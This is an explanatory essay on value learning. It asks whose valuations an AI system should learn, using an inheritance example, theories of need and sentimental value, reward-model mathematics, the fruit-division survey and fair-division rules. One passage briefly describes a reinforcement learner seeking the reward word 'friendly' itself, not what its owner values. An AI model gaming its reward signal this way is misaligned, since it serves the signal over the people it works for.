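# Whose valuations an AI system should learn: personal attachment, relationships and need

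## What it means to learn a valuation, and why people's valuations differ

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to build systems that infer what people value from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. A valuation is the worth a person assigns to an outcome or object, which they may show through a choice, ranking, rating or price. People often value the same thing differently, so a system that acts for several people needs a way to decide whose valuations count, and how much.

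In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben's father has died and left a winter coat. Ana already owns a warm coat but would pay 300 dollars for her father's. Ben has no coat and can pay at most 40 dollars. The family asks an AI system who should have the coat and tells it to do what people value.

If the system goes by money, Ana gets the coat. But how much people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want the coat, and Ben has very little. The system could instead ask each of them to rate how much they want the coat from 0 to 10. If both answer 9, the ratings don't settle who should get it, and the two nines may not mean the same thing. People use rating scales differently, which is why *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures each rater's inconsistency against their own baseline. If the system goes by need, Ben gets the coat because he is the one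 who will be cold.

A system could also follow the wish of whoever gave the instruction. In AI research, the person or body a system acts for is called its principal. Suppose the principal is an aunt who is winding up the estate and wants to sell the coat with the furniture and split the proceeds. A system that follows her wish gives the coat to neither of them. All of these are fair readings of "do what people value", and we could not choose between them by collecting more data about the coat.

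### Attachment, need and partiality

Ana already has a warm coat, so warmth cannot explain why she values this one at 300 dollars. She is responding to its sentimental value. According to Guy Fletcher's *Sentimental Value* (2009), a thing has sentimental value when it is valuable for its own sake because of certain facts about its history. A family member, friend or romantic partner may have owned, given or used it, or someone may have used or acquired it during a significant experience. An identical coat from the same shop would have none of this history.

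Fletcher relies here on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who separated two contrasts that earlier writers had treated as one. The first is between things that are good for their own sake and things that are good as a means. The second is between value that comes from a thing's own properties, such as thick wool, and value that comes from its relations to other things. This allows for something to be good for its own sake because of its relations, which G. E. Moore's older theory did not. Fletcher puts sentimental value in this category, along with the value of war memorials and historical documents. A machine learning system that describes coats by size, warmth and condition cannot represent any difference between the father's coat and an exact copy, so it would have to treat Ana's price as an error.

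Fletcher thinks people's behaviour fits badly with the sceptical view that the coat is only a means to comfort or fond memories, though he doubts that any argument refutes this view conclusively. People refuse to trade such things for something that would give them slightly more comfort, and the refusal seems reasonable. Enough of some other good may persuade them, but they then regret the loss, which would make little sense if they had merely traded less comfort for more. He also mentions keepsakes of a dead spouse or friend that make their owners less happy on balance but that the owners still cherish. The keepsakes are better evidence than the regret, because a sceptic can put regret down to habit, but it is hard to explain an object that reliably lowers its owner's mood as a means of raising it.

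Fletcher's definition also covers Ben, because he was the man's son. Ben's 40 dollars may come from attachment, the cold, or both.

What other people owe someone because of her attachment to a thing is a separate question. Fletcher suggests that they may owe only respect, meaning that they should not damage the thing but need not pay for its upkeep. On that view, Ana's attachment gives Ben a reason not to cut the coat up for rags, but it is much less clear that it gives him a reason to go cold.

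Need is what a person requires to avoid serious harm, however strongly he or she wants it. Ben might prefer to spend his 40 dollars on a concert ticket, but he would still need a coat in January. Fletcher borrows from Joel Feinberg an example of wanting something without needing it, in which a person is so fond of an old shirt that he wears it in a freezing gale when he needs something heavier. T. M. Scanlon uses "urgency" for the moral strength of a claim on others, as distinct from the strength of the preference behind it, and Ben's claim looks the more urgent.

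Ana might also give up the coat for Ben's sake. If she would do this for her brother but not for an equally cold stranger, she shows partiality, which means giving more weight to people one has a relationship with than to strangers. Philosophers distinguish agent-neutral reasons, which everyone shares, from agent-relative reasons, which depend on who one is. Anyone who can help Ben has an agent-neutral reason to do so, because he will be cold. Ana also has an agent-relative reason to help him because he is her brother, while the stranger's sister has an agent-relative reason to help the stranger.

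An AI system has no brother of its own, so the weight it should give to partiality depends on its principal and its task. If it acts for Ana alone, there is a good case for giving her agent-relative reasons the weight she gives them, much as a lawyer pursues a client's interests rather than the public's. If it hands out coats for a city, favouring Ben in the same way would be nepotism.

Valuations can therefore differ because of taste, because of a relationship to an object, or because of a relationship to a person. Substitution is a rough test for telling these apart:

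| Source of the difference | Example | What a substitution does |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Ana likes heavy wool, Ben prefers a light jacket | An exact copy of the coat leaves the difference as it was |
| Relationship to an object | Ana wants the coat her father wore | An exact copy is worth much less to her |
| Relationship to a person | Ana would give the coat to her brother | With an equally cold stranger in Ben's place, she is less willing |

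Attachment and partiality are relational valuations because they depend on the valuer's relationship to the object or person valued. Need, which is not in the table, depends on what will happen to Ben without a coat, regardless of what he or anyone else thinks of the coat.

### From a pool of possible goals to learning from comparisons

Daniel Dewey proposed value learners in *Learning What to Value* (2011) to address a weakness in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent to maximise a reward signal. The agent's goal is reward, which can differ from what people want. *Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, gives the example of an owner who keeps describing certain actions as "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to seek out the word itself, while a value learner would treat it as a clue to what the owner values.

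Dewey's agent begins with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores every outcome. In LessWrong's summary, the agent gives each function a probability based on the evidence so far, and chooses actions by their expected score across the whole pool. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a later version from Bostrom, in which the agent might be 3 per cent confident in one function and 17 per cent in another, and acts on the weighted average.

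Suppose a shop offers Ana a newer, warmer coat in exchange for her father's, and an AI system has to advise her. The system considers two possible functions for her valuation. In the first, only warmth matters and the exchange scores +8. In the second, the coat's history matters and the exchange scores −20. If the system gives the warmth function a probability of 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4, and it recommends the exchange. Ana then refuses to trade her father's coat for an exact copy with 50 dollars in the pocket. If this lowers the probability of the warmth function to 10 per cent, the expected score becomes 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.2, and the system advises her to keep the coat. Both calculations assume that a point in one function is worth the same as a point in the other.

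Dewey's method requires the designer to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. The arithmetic is the same whether the evidence comes from Ana, Ben or their aunt, so the method doesn't determine whose values to learn. Petersen treats that choice as a separate ethical problem, which would remain even if the learning worked perfectly. Later proposals keep Dewey's idea of uncertainty about the goal. In assistance games, for example, a machine helps a person without knowing that person's goal.

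Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what a person values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Statistics about other people can help in some areas, such as music recommendation, but de Font-Reaulx argues that they are unreliable where a person's circumstances are highly individual. We can infer little about how much Ana values her coat from what buyers generally pay for used ones.

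His own remedy is to infer values from other values. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably wants to avoid the flu, and so would value other ways of avoiding it. A plain utility score records how much the person values the vaccination, but not why. In the coat case, Ben needs warmth, which any warm coat would supply, while Ana wants her father's coat in particular. She could take it and give Ben her own. A system that stored one number for each sibling could not find that solution.

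However, the method probably works better for Ben than for Ana. De Font-Reaulx infers values by tracing what each one is a means to, but if Fletcher is right, Ana's valuation of the coat is not wholly a means to anything. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises alignment research more broadly for adopting utility maximisation and rational choice theory from economics despite their fundamental weaknesses.

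Many systems now learn from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing a computer game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. The researchers used the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs by how much people are predicted to prefer them. They then trained the agent to earn high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

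Participants could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues recorded ties as an even split and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. If a person refused to weigh her father's coat against a sum of money, a dataset built on the same rule would omit her refusal. Language-model developers have since widely adopted the comparison method, with an annotator reading two responses to a prompt and picking the better one.

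### The Bradley–Terry model and its unit

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. If option A has the score s(A) and option B has the score s(B), then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the father's coat scores 2 for some person and a new coat scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and we would expect this person to pick the father's coat about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 2 it is about 0.88. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict the recorded choices.

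The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. If a person always made the same choice between the same options, the data would show how the person ranks them but not how far apart they are. The model infers those distances from how often the person chooses differently, so the unit of its scale depends on how inconsistent the person is.

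Suppose Ana chooses between her father's coat and a new one on a hundred occasions and picks her father's 99 times. The fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 99/1, about 4.6. Ben faces the same choice and picks his father's coat 73 times, for a difference of about 1. It does not follow that Ana cares 4.6 times as much as Ben. To see why, write the consistency of the chooser into the formula as a separate number k, and let u stand for the strength of the underlying valuation:

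P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (u(A) − u(B))))

Ana's record fits a gap in u of 4.6 with k = 1 and a gap of 1 with k = 4.6 equally well. In the second case, she values the coat exactly as Ben does (if his k is 1) but answers more consistently, perhaps because Ben was tired or hurried through the questions. The choices determine only the product of k and the gap. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying all of a person's utilities by some factor predicts the same choices as multiplying the person's sensitivity by that factor.

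Economists who study travel choices know this problem. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that differences between people's fitted parameters may reflect different tastes, different amounts of noise, or both. They also argue that more flexible distributions are the only reason the more elaborate models, which seemed to separate tastes from noise, fitted the data better. They make an exception for work that uses further information, such as a second kind of measurement alongside the choices. That information might distinguish someone who chooses carelessly from someone who has no strong preference, but it would not establish that a unit of Ana's valuation matters as much as a unit of Ben's.

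The problem is worst for people whose choices never vary. If someone always picks a five-button coat over a four-button one, for no reason he cares about, the fitted difference in value between the coats has no upper limit. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because human raters make some errors even when the better option is obvious. This limits how confident the model's predictions can become, but it assumes the same error rate for everyone.

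Asking people how strongly they prefer an option does not remove the difficulty. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined labels in which annotators rated the strength of a preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. The paper notes that its test of these labels cannot distinguish a larger gap between two options from a gap that is larger relative to the noise. The paper compares prompts, but the same doubt applies when comparing people.

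To judge that one person gains or loses more than another is to make an interpersonal comparison, which requires a further assumption when scores are fitted separately to each person. One could assume that everybody is equally consistent, so that k is the same for Ana and Ben. Or one could score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* does to fix the scale of utility. Ana and Ben would then each score 1 with the coat and 0 without it. This treats losing a keepsake and spending the winter without a coat as equally bad, though none of their choices supports that.

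### Combining valuations or keeping them apart

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the central welfare question in learning from human feedback is whose preferences the system follows. The survey notes that a single reward model trained on pooled labels contains an implicit aggregation rule, a way of combining many people's valuations into one ranking or score.

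One long-established rule is the Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot and adds the scores. With three options, a ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Suppose five relatives vote on the coat:

| Ballots | Ana gets it | Sell it and split the money | Ben gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relatives: Ana, then sale, then Ben | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
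| Two relatives: sale, then Ben, then Ana | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The sale wins, although three of the five relatives put Ana first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as generally favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. It also reports a theorem that, under idealised conditions, training a Bradley–Terry model on raters' pooled judgements ranks options in the same order as their Borda scores.

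The Borda count treats one step on any ballot as equal to one step on any other, although it looks neutral between persons because it needs no information about how strongly they feel. An uncle who barely minds what happens to the coat affects the totals as much as Ben does, and the ballots do not record that Ben has no other coat.

The alternative is personalisation, which means learning each person's valuations separately and using them to serve that person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one method. The system learns a small set of scoring functions shared by all annotators and a personal set of weights on those functions for each annotator, so it needs only a few comparisons to fit the weights for a new person. Personalisation does not require interpersonal comparison when each person can have a separate result, as when two people ask a chatbot for different styles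 of answer. But the father left only one coat. Accurate personal models would predict that Ana and Ben both want it, and the family would still have to decide who gets it.

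## Dividing fruit by need and by taste: a survey experiment

Ana and Ben's family has to decide whether his need for a coat outweighs her attachment to it. To find out how people make such judgements, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked respondents to divide fruit between two men, Jones and Smith. In some versions the men needed the fruit for their health, and in others they just liked it, but the numbers were the same.

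Most respondents had applied to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. These applicants were mostly aged 18 to 23, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The researchers added one question to the end of each applicant's entrance examination and allowed five minutes for it. Applicants read a short list of divisions and marked the one they thought most just. They could also write in another, but few did.

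### The vitamin version

There are 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and more is better. They cannot trade afterwards.

Avocados are useless to Jones, so suppose Smith gets all 12. If Jones gets g grapefruit and Smith gets the rest, then

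Jones's vitamins = 100g

Smith's vitamins = 50 × 12 + 50 × (12 − g) = 1,200 − 50g

Total = 1,200 + 50g

The total grows with g, so it is largest when Jones gets all 12 grapefruit. He then has 1,200 milligrams and Smith has 600. This is the utilitarian division, because Yaari and Bar-Hillel define utilitarianism as maximising the sum of utilities. A market in which each man starts with half of everything would produce the same division, because Jones would swap his six avocados for Smith's six grapefruit.

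Another rule, maximin, makes the worse-off person as well off as possible. Jones is worse off with fewer than eight grapefruit, and Smith is worse off if Jones has more than eight. Maximin therefore gives Jones eight, and each man gets 800 milligrams.

Equal shares would give each man six of each fruit, and so 600 milligrams. This division also gives both men the same amount, but it wastes Jones's six avocados, which would have given Smith another 300 milligrams. Of the 163 people who answered, 82 per cent chose the maximin division, 8 per cent chose equal shares and only 2 per cent chose the largest total.

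### The taste version

In the taste version, Jones likes grapefruit very much and will buy any number at up to $1 a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The men are in the same income-tax bracket, which makes it less likely that Smith offers less because he is poorer. A different group of 122 people answered this version.

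| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamins in the vitamin version (Jones, Smith) | Chose it, vitamin version | Chose it, taste version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% |
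| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% |

Respondents largely agreed on how to divide fruit wanted for its vitamins, but disagreed when taste was at stake. The difference between the two cases grew when Yaari and Bar-Hillel reduced the vitamins or pleasure Smith got from fruit. At 20 milligrams per fruit instead of 50, Smith needs eight grapefruit and all the avocados to match Jones, so that each man gets 400 milligrams. Of 146 people, 82 per cent chose this division. In the taste version, when Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, 6 per cent of 102 people chose the same division, and 47 per cent gave Jones every grapefruit.

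Even for vitamins, respondents would take only so much from Jones. When Smith gets just 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, giving both men equal amounts of vitamins leaves Jones with two grapefruit and 200 milligrams, although nothing about his own body has changed. Only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose this division, while 27 per cent split the grapefruit evenly and gave Smith the avocados.

The contrast between the vitamin and taste versions is large, but need may not be the only cause. A milligram of a vitamin is the same for everyone, so respondents can see when two men have equal amounts. They can be much less sure that a dollar's worth of grapefruit gives Jones as much pleasure as a dollar's worth gives Smith, so some may have given up on equality in the taste version. But the vitamin version is a mild test of need, because it gives no indication that either man will fall ill without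 more fruit. Respondents might have favoured the worse-off man more strongly if he had been in danger.

Another version shows that respondents also cared about how the fruit itself was divided. Both men had medical needs, and the researchers chose numbers that kept the possible pairs of outcomes the same as in the original. Jones needed vitamin F from grapefruit, but also some vitamin G from avocados to absorb it, while Smith needed only vitamin G. Of 110 people, 37 per cent chose equal outcomes and 38 per cent chose the largest total, which only 2 per cent had chosen before. This may be because the largest total now gave each man six avocados, the only fruit both could use, so it looked like an even split. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers mistakenly left out one of the original options.

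The researchers ran the closest replications themselves. Two groups of economists and graduate students, one in the United States and one in Israel, gave almost identical answers to the vitamin question. A follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), again reports that people give the larger share to the less efficient user when needs differ and to the more efficient user when pleasure differs.

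Later studies mostly address other questions. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) used a questionnaire to compare fairness criteria such as maximin and envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's share. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) argues that we cannot tell from mathematical definitions of fairness which of them reflect human values. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates language models against those values, but there seems to be no published test that gives a model the vitamin and taste versions side by side. Such a test would need new names and numbers, since the 1984 questions may be in a model's training data.

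### Scanlon's monument

The survey records what people think is just, but not whether they are right. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) gives a philosophical argument for treating needs and preferences differently. Nearly every moral theory has to compare what different people gain and lose. A subjective standard compares these gains and losses using only the preferences of the people affected, and an objective standard uses something else. Scanlon argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about which claims are urgent.

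Scanlon's best-known example, which Cohen (1989) quotes at length in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thinks it doesn't follow that strangers have as much reason to help with the monument as to help the man eat, even if both would be equally burdensome for them. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project he cares about so much, but not one as strong as a claim to food.

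In an interview with Politika, Scanlon traced this concern to his early reading in game theory and social choice. He loved the techniques but was frustrated that the conclusions depended so heavily on whatever preferences one started with.

It is harder to explain why objective standards should prevail. One explanation is that people can shape their preferences over time, so a person could deliberately develop a strong preference and then demand that others satisfy it. Scanlon rejects this as the whole explanation, because an interest seems to give a person the same claim to help whether or not he took it up deliberately. He suggests instead that an interest a person could take up by choice is also one he might never have had, which indicates that it is peripheral to a human life.

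Scanlon wrote that the reasons for objective standards seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning could become circular if, for example, we say that food is more urgent than a monument because hunger does more damage to a life. If the monument builder disagrees, we can only show that hunger does more damage by using a standard of damage other than his own, which is the kind of standard we were trying to justify. Wisniewski, in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, questions whether well-being has any element independent of everyone's desires, interests and preferences.

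The fruit experiment shows that the intuition Scanlon was trying to justify is common outside philosophy. It does not remove this circularity, since the respondents' answers may rest on the same intuition.

### Expensive tastes

If what Smith will pay measures his enjoyment, the Smith who offers 20 cents needs more fruit than Jones to get the same enjoyment. Philosophers call this an expensive taste. John Rawls imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice required equal satisfaction, we would have to give the wine drinker a higher income. Rawls replied that citizens help form their preferences and can take responsibility for them.

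Ronald Dworkin drew a more general distinction, which Cohen describes in order to criticise. Dworkin would compensate people for lacking material resources or physical and mental capacities, but not for having expensive tastes. His example is Louis, who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which he counts as handicaps. His distinction fits the survey fairly well, since a poor metabolism is a physical incapacity and a mild liking for fruit is not.

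Cohen thinks whether people should be compensated for a disadvantage depends on whether it comes from choice or bad luck. He agrees that others should not pay for Louis's eggs, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop the taste. In Cohen's own example, Paul loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred can easily afford to fish. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Unlike Dworkin, Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography.

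The difference matters for need as well. Some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as others do. They did not choose to feel the cold, and their discomfort seems a good reason to help with their heating bills, even if it doesn't stop them from doing anything. Cohen says that under Dworkin's theory, their need for extra warmth would count as an expensive taste and they would get no compensation for it.

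Cohen also disagrees with Scanlon about whether the origin of a taste matters. He imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now lose. One took it up knowing the cost, while the other acquired it before it unforeseeably became expensive. Cohen thinks the second person has a stronger claim of justice. This seems right when everything else is equal, but it is compatible with Scanlon's point, because a monument could still be less urgent than food even if the builder didn't choose his religion.

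Cohen revised his view after Scanlon objected that it would be odd to compensate a believer for the guilt his religion causes him, even if he never chose the religion. Cohen then limited compensation to disadvantages that people did not choose and would choose to be without. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he would not choose to lose the guilt, but a lover of expensive music would gladly have the same music at a lower price. According to Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later gave up the view that no chosen disadvantage calls for compensation, because of expensive tastes that rest on a judgement of value.

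The fruit survey cannot show whether respondents agree with Dworkin or Cohen, because the taste version does not explain how the two recipients acquired their tastes. Researchers could separate the two views by adding a sentence stating either that Smith was born with a weak sense of taste or that he had trained himself to enjoy only rare fruit.

### An attachment that is also a need

Liking grapefruit is a trivial preference, so we can't learn much about attachments from the survey. Suppose a refugee has one photograph of her family and no other record of their faces. Scanlon's distinction looks too harsh if it gives the photograph no more weight than the monument.

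Scanlon considered whether an interest that only some people have could create urgent claims, and religion was the closest he came to an example. He suggested that we protect religion because it, or something like it, has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen asks how the other thing must resemble religion. If it only has to matter as much to the person, the standard is subjective again, and Cohen can find no other way in which something in every normal life resembles religion.

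The photograph raises the same difficulty. Most people could do without it if it is described only as a picture. It serves an interest that almost everybody has if it is described as a link to one's family, but so does every ring and teacup that a relative left behind. A better test is what would happen to the refugee without it. Someone with ten albums could lose one photograph and still remember her mother's face, while the refugee might suffer serious and lasting harm. Her attachment can therefore be a need, and the evidence is that she has no other photograph and no way of getting one. The strength of her wish is a clue to the harm, but another person could wish as strongly for something he would soon forget.

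This objection broadens what counts as a need, but it doesn't show that preferences should decide. Meeting the refugee's need also usually takes nothing from other people, because nobody else wants the photograph. If an evacuation bag had room for only the photograph or a stranger's insulin, the insulin should still go in.

### Overriding what people want

A standard that ranks food above the monument may seem paternalistic, since the man prefers the monument. *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too* (Bruenig, 2013) raises this objection to using Scanlon's argument to favour benefits in kind over cash. Bruenig holds that a cash transfer is income owed to the recipient, like a wage, and that if spending income on religious monuments is bad, the government should ban it for rich and poor alike.

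This is a good argument against controlling how poor people spend their money, but Scanlon's claim is about how much other people owe them. A city could give someone the cost of a decent diet in cash and let him spend it on stone for a monument. That would respect his choice without owing him the price of the monument. The amount owed and the freedom to choose how to use it are harder to separate when the city hands out food instead of cash.

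Yaari and Bar-Hillel found a sharper form of the problem in a version about beliefs. Nobody knows how much vitamin F the fruit contains. Jones believes that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, while Smith believes that each has 50. The true amounts are the same for both men, which seems to support equal shares. But both would prefer that Jones get nine grapefruit and Smith get everything else, so insisting on equal shares would override both men's preferences. Of 145 people, 34 per cent still chose equal shares, while 51 per cent chose the division in which each man believes he is getting 800 milligrams.

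The researchers then removed the coercion. Two brothers inherit 1,000 dollars. One firmly believes the sum is 1,200 dollars, and the other firmly believes it is 800. They are not on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other gets. Of 62 people, 52 per cent gave each brother 500 dollars. The other 48 per cent respected beliefs they knew to be false, giving the first brother 600 dollars and the second 400 so that each would think he had received half.

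In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve proposes that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, cover the things each person wants for herself and reflect the relative importance she gives them. The monument builder could see his values reflected in a standard that gives some weight to worship, but he could not demand that it follow his ranking exactly, because it also applies to other people.

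### What choices leave out

Suppose a value learner watches Jones and Smith choose between fruits. In both the vitamin and the taste version, Jones values each grapefruit at 100 and each avocado at 0, while Smith values each grapefruit or avocado at 50. The men make the same choices in both versions, so the system learns the same valuations. Any fixed rule that divides the fruit using those valuations alone must therefore divide it the same way in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel found this for all nine of the rules they examined, including utilitarianism and maximin.

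We can use the survey's percentages to estimate how much less often a system would match respondents' answers if it couldn't tell the two versions apart. When Smith's number is 20, a system that must give one answer to both versions does best by giving Jones four grapefruit. This matches 82 per cent of respondents on vitamins and 6 per cent on tastes, an average of 44 per cent. A system that could tell the versions apart could choose the most popular answer to each and match 82 and 47 per cent, an average of 64.5 per cent. When Smith's number is 50, the average rises much less, from 55 to 58.5 per cent, because respondents disagreed so much about tastes.

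More observations of the same choices would not help, but different choices might. As de Font-Reaulx's method of inferring values from other values would suggest, the system could offer Jones a vitamin pill:

| Why Jones picks grapefruit | Would he take a vitamin F pill instead? | What would a medical test show? |
|---|---|---|
| His body absorbs vitamin F only from grapefruit | Yes, if it gives him more of the vitamin | He gets nothing from avocados |
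| He likes the flavour | No | Nothing that explains his choice |
| He wrongly believes avocados contain no vitamin F | Yes, if he believes it gives him more | He absorbs the vitamin from both fruits |

The pill distinguishes taste from the other two reasons, but not a real need from a mistaken belief in one. A person can also need something that his choices never reveal. The monument builder always picks stone over food, so a system that learned only from his choices would infer that food matters less to him than stone, even as he grew thinner.

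To distinguish needs from tastes as the respondents did, a system must therefore know why each person wants a thing, what he already has, and what will happen to him without it. If Cohen is right, it must also know how he came by his preference. It could ask people for some of this information, but they would then have a motive to describe their tastes as needs. Yaari and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem by assuming that the recipients regard telling the truth as a moral duty. In the vitamin version, doctors supply the facts about each man's body. A system that divided real goods would need comparable evidence from someone other than the claimant.

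Some claims would not fit a single category even if the evidence were honest and complete. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials for his art. They could not say whether this was a need, a taste or something else, such as productivity, and they thought most real claims were mixtures of this kind.

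## Dividing an inheritance: rules that use each person's own valuations

Families usually have to divide an estate without agreeing on whether each claim rests on need, taste or attachment. Each heir can give every item a number for how much they value it, and the family can then apply a rule to those numbers. Mathematicians and economists call the study of such rules fair division. The rules use each heir's own valuations to measure that heir's share, so the family doesn't have to agree on what a father's coat is worth.

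### Sealed bids

In the 1940s, the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure that uses money. Each heir privately writes down what an item is worth to them, and the highest bidder takes it and compensates the others. If Ana bids 300 dollars for the coat and Ben bids 40, it works like this:

1. Ana gets the coat because her bid is higher.
2. Each heir's fair share is half of their own bid, which is 150 dollars for Ana and 20 for Ben.
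3. Ana has a coat worth 300 dollars to her, or 150 more than her share, so she pays 150 into a pot.
4. Ben takes his 20 dollars out of the pot.
5. They split the remaining 130 dollars, 65 each.

Overall, Ana pays Ben 85 dollars. The coat is worth 300 dollars to her, so she comes out 215 dollars ahead, and Ben comes out 85 dollars ahead. Each gets 65 dollars more than half of what they thought the coat was worth, so by their own valuations both do better than an equal split.

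For two heirs, if the higher bid is a and the lower bid is b, the steps reduce to

Payment = a/2 − (a/2 − b/2)/2 = (a + b)/4

Under the formula, Ben receives less because he has little money. If he could have bid 200 dollars, he would have received 125, so he loses 25 cents for every dollar he cannot bid. His payment also depends on how attached Ana is to the coat. Suppose a new warm coat costs 80 dollars. With Ana's 85 dollars, Ben can buy one. If Ana had cared less and bid 60, she would still have won the coat, but Ben would have received only 25 dollars. With his own 40 he would have had 65, so he would have gone cold even though his need was the same.

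The procedure also gives both of them a reason to misstate their valuations. If Ben guesses that Ana will bid 300, he can bid 290 and collect 147.50. This is risky, because if she bids only 280, he wins the coat and owes her 142.50, which he doesn't have. Ana could underbid too, and at 41 dollars she would pay only 20.25. This would be hard for strangers to do well, but siblings often know exactly what each other cares about. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* cites several experiments in which participants' strategic answers removed fairness properties that the procedures would otherwise have guaranteed.

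### Points instead of money

An heir's wealth matters less if everyone bids with points. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 points to spread over three items:

| | Coat | Piano | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 50 |

One rule is to choose the division with the largest product of the two heirs' totals, which economists call maximum Nash welfare. A division that leaves either heir with nothing has a product of zero, so only six divisions are worth comparing:

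| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's points | Ben's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, piano | Car | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Coat | Piano, car | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Piano | Coat, car | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Piano, car | Coat | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Car | Coat, piano | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Coat, car | Piano | 70 | 10 | 700 |

Ana gets the coat and piano, and Ben gets the car. Neither envies the other, though Ben comes close, since he values Ana's two items at 50 points in total, the same as the car.

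This division also has the largest sum of points, 130, but maximising the product and maximising the sum can lead to different divisions. Suppose Ana had tripled her numbers to 150, 90 and 60. She would have the highest number for every item, and a rule that maximised the sum would give her all three. The product rule would still give Ben the car, because tripling Ana's numbers triples every product without changing their order. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate between Ana's points and Ben's, which avoids the interpersonal comparison that caused trouble with fitted preference scores.

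Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed another points method, Adjusted Winner, for two people who want equal totals. Each item initially goes to whoever gave it more points, so Ana has 80 points and Ben has 50. Ana then has to hand something over, starting with the item for which her points are lowest relative to Ben's. The ratio is 50/40 = 1.25 for the coat and 30/10 = 3 for the piano, so she starts with the coat. If she gives up a fraction x of it, the totals are equal when

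80 − 50x = 50 + 40x

This gives x = 1/3. Ana keeps the piano and two thirds of the coat, Ben gets the car and one third of the coat, and each has about 63.3 points.

Cutting off Ben's third would ruin the coat, so the heirs need another way to share it. Ben could wear it for four months of the year. The family could also sell it and give him a third of the proceeds, but then Ana would not have her 63.3 points, because she put 50 points on wearing her father's coat, not on receiving two thirds of its second-hand price. A better option is for Ana to keep the coat and buy Ben out of his third.

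Unlike the product rule, Adjusted Winner compares how well off the heirs are, because it treats them as equally well off when their point totals match. This is reasonable only if one of Ana's points means as much as one of Ben's. Giving both heirs the same number of points assumes this without evidence.

### What the points leave out

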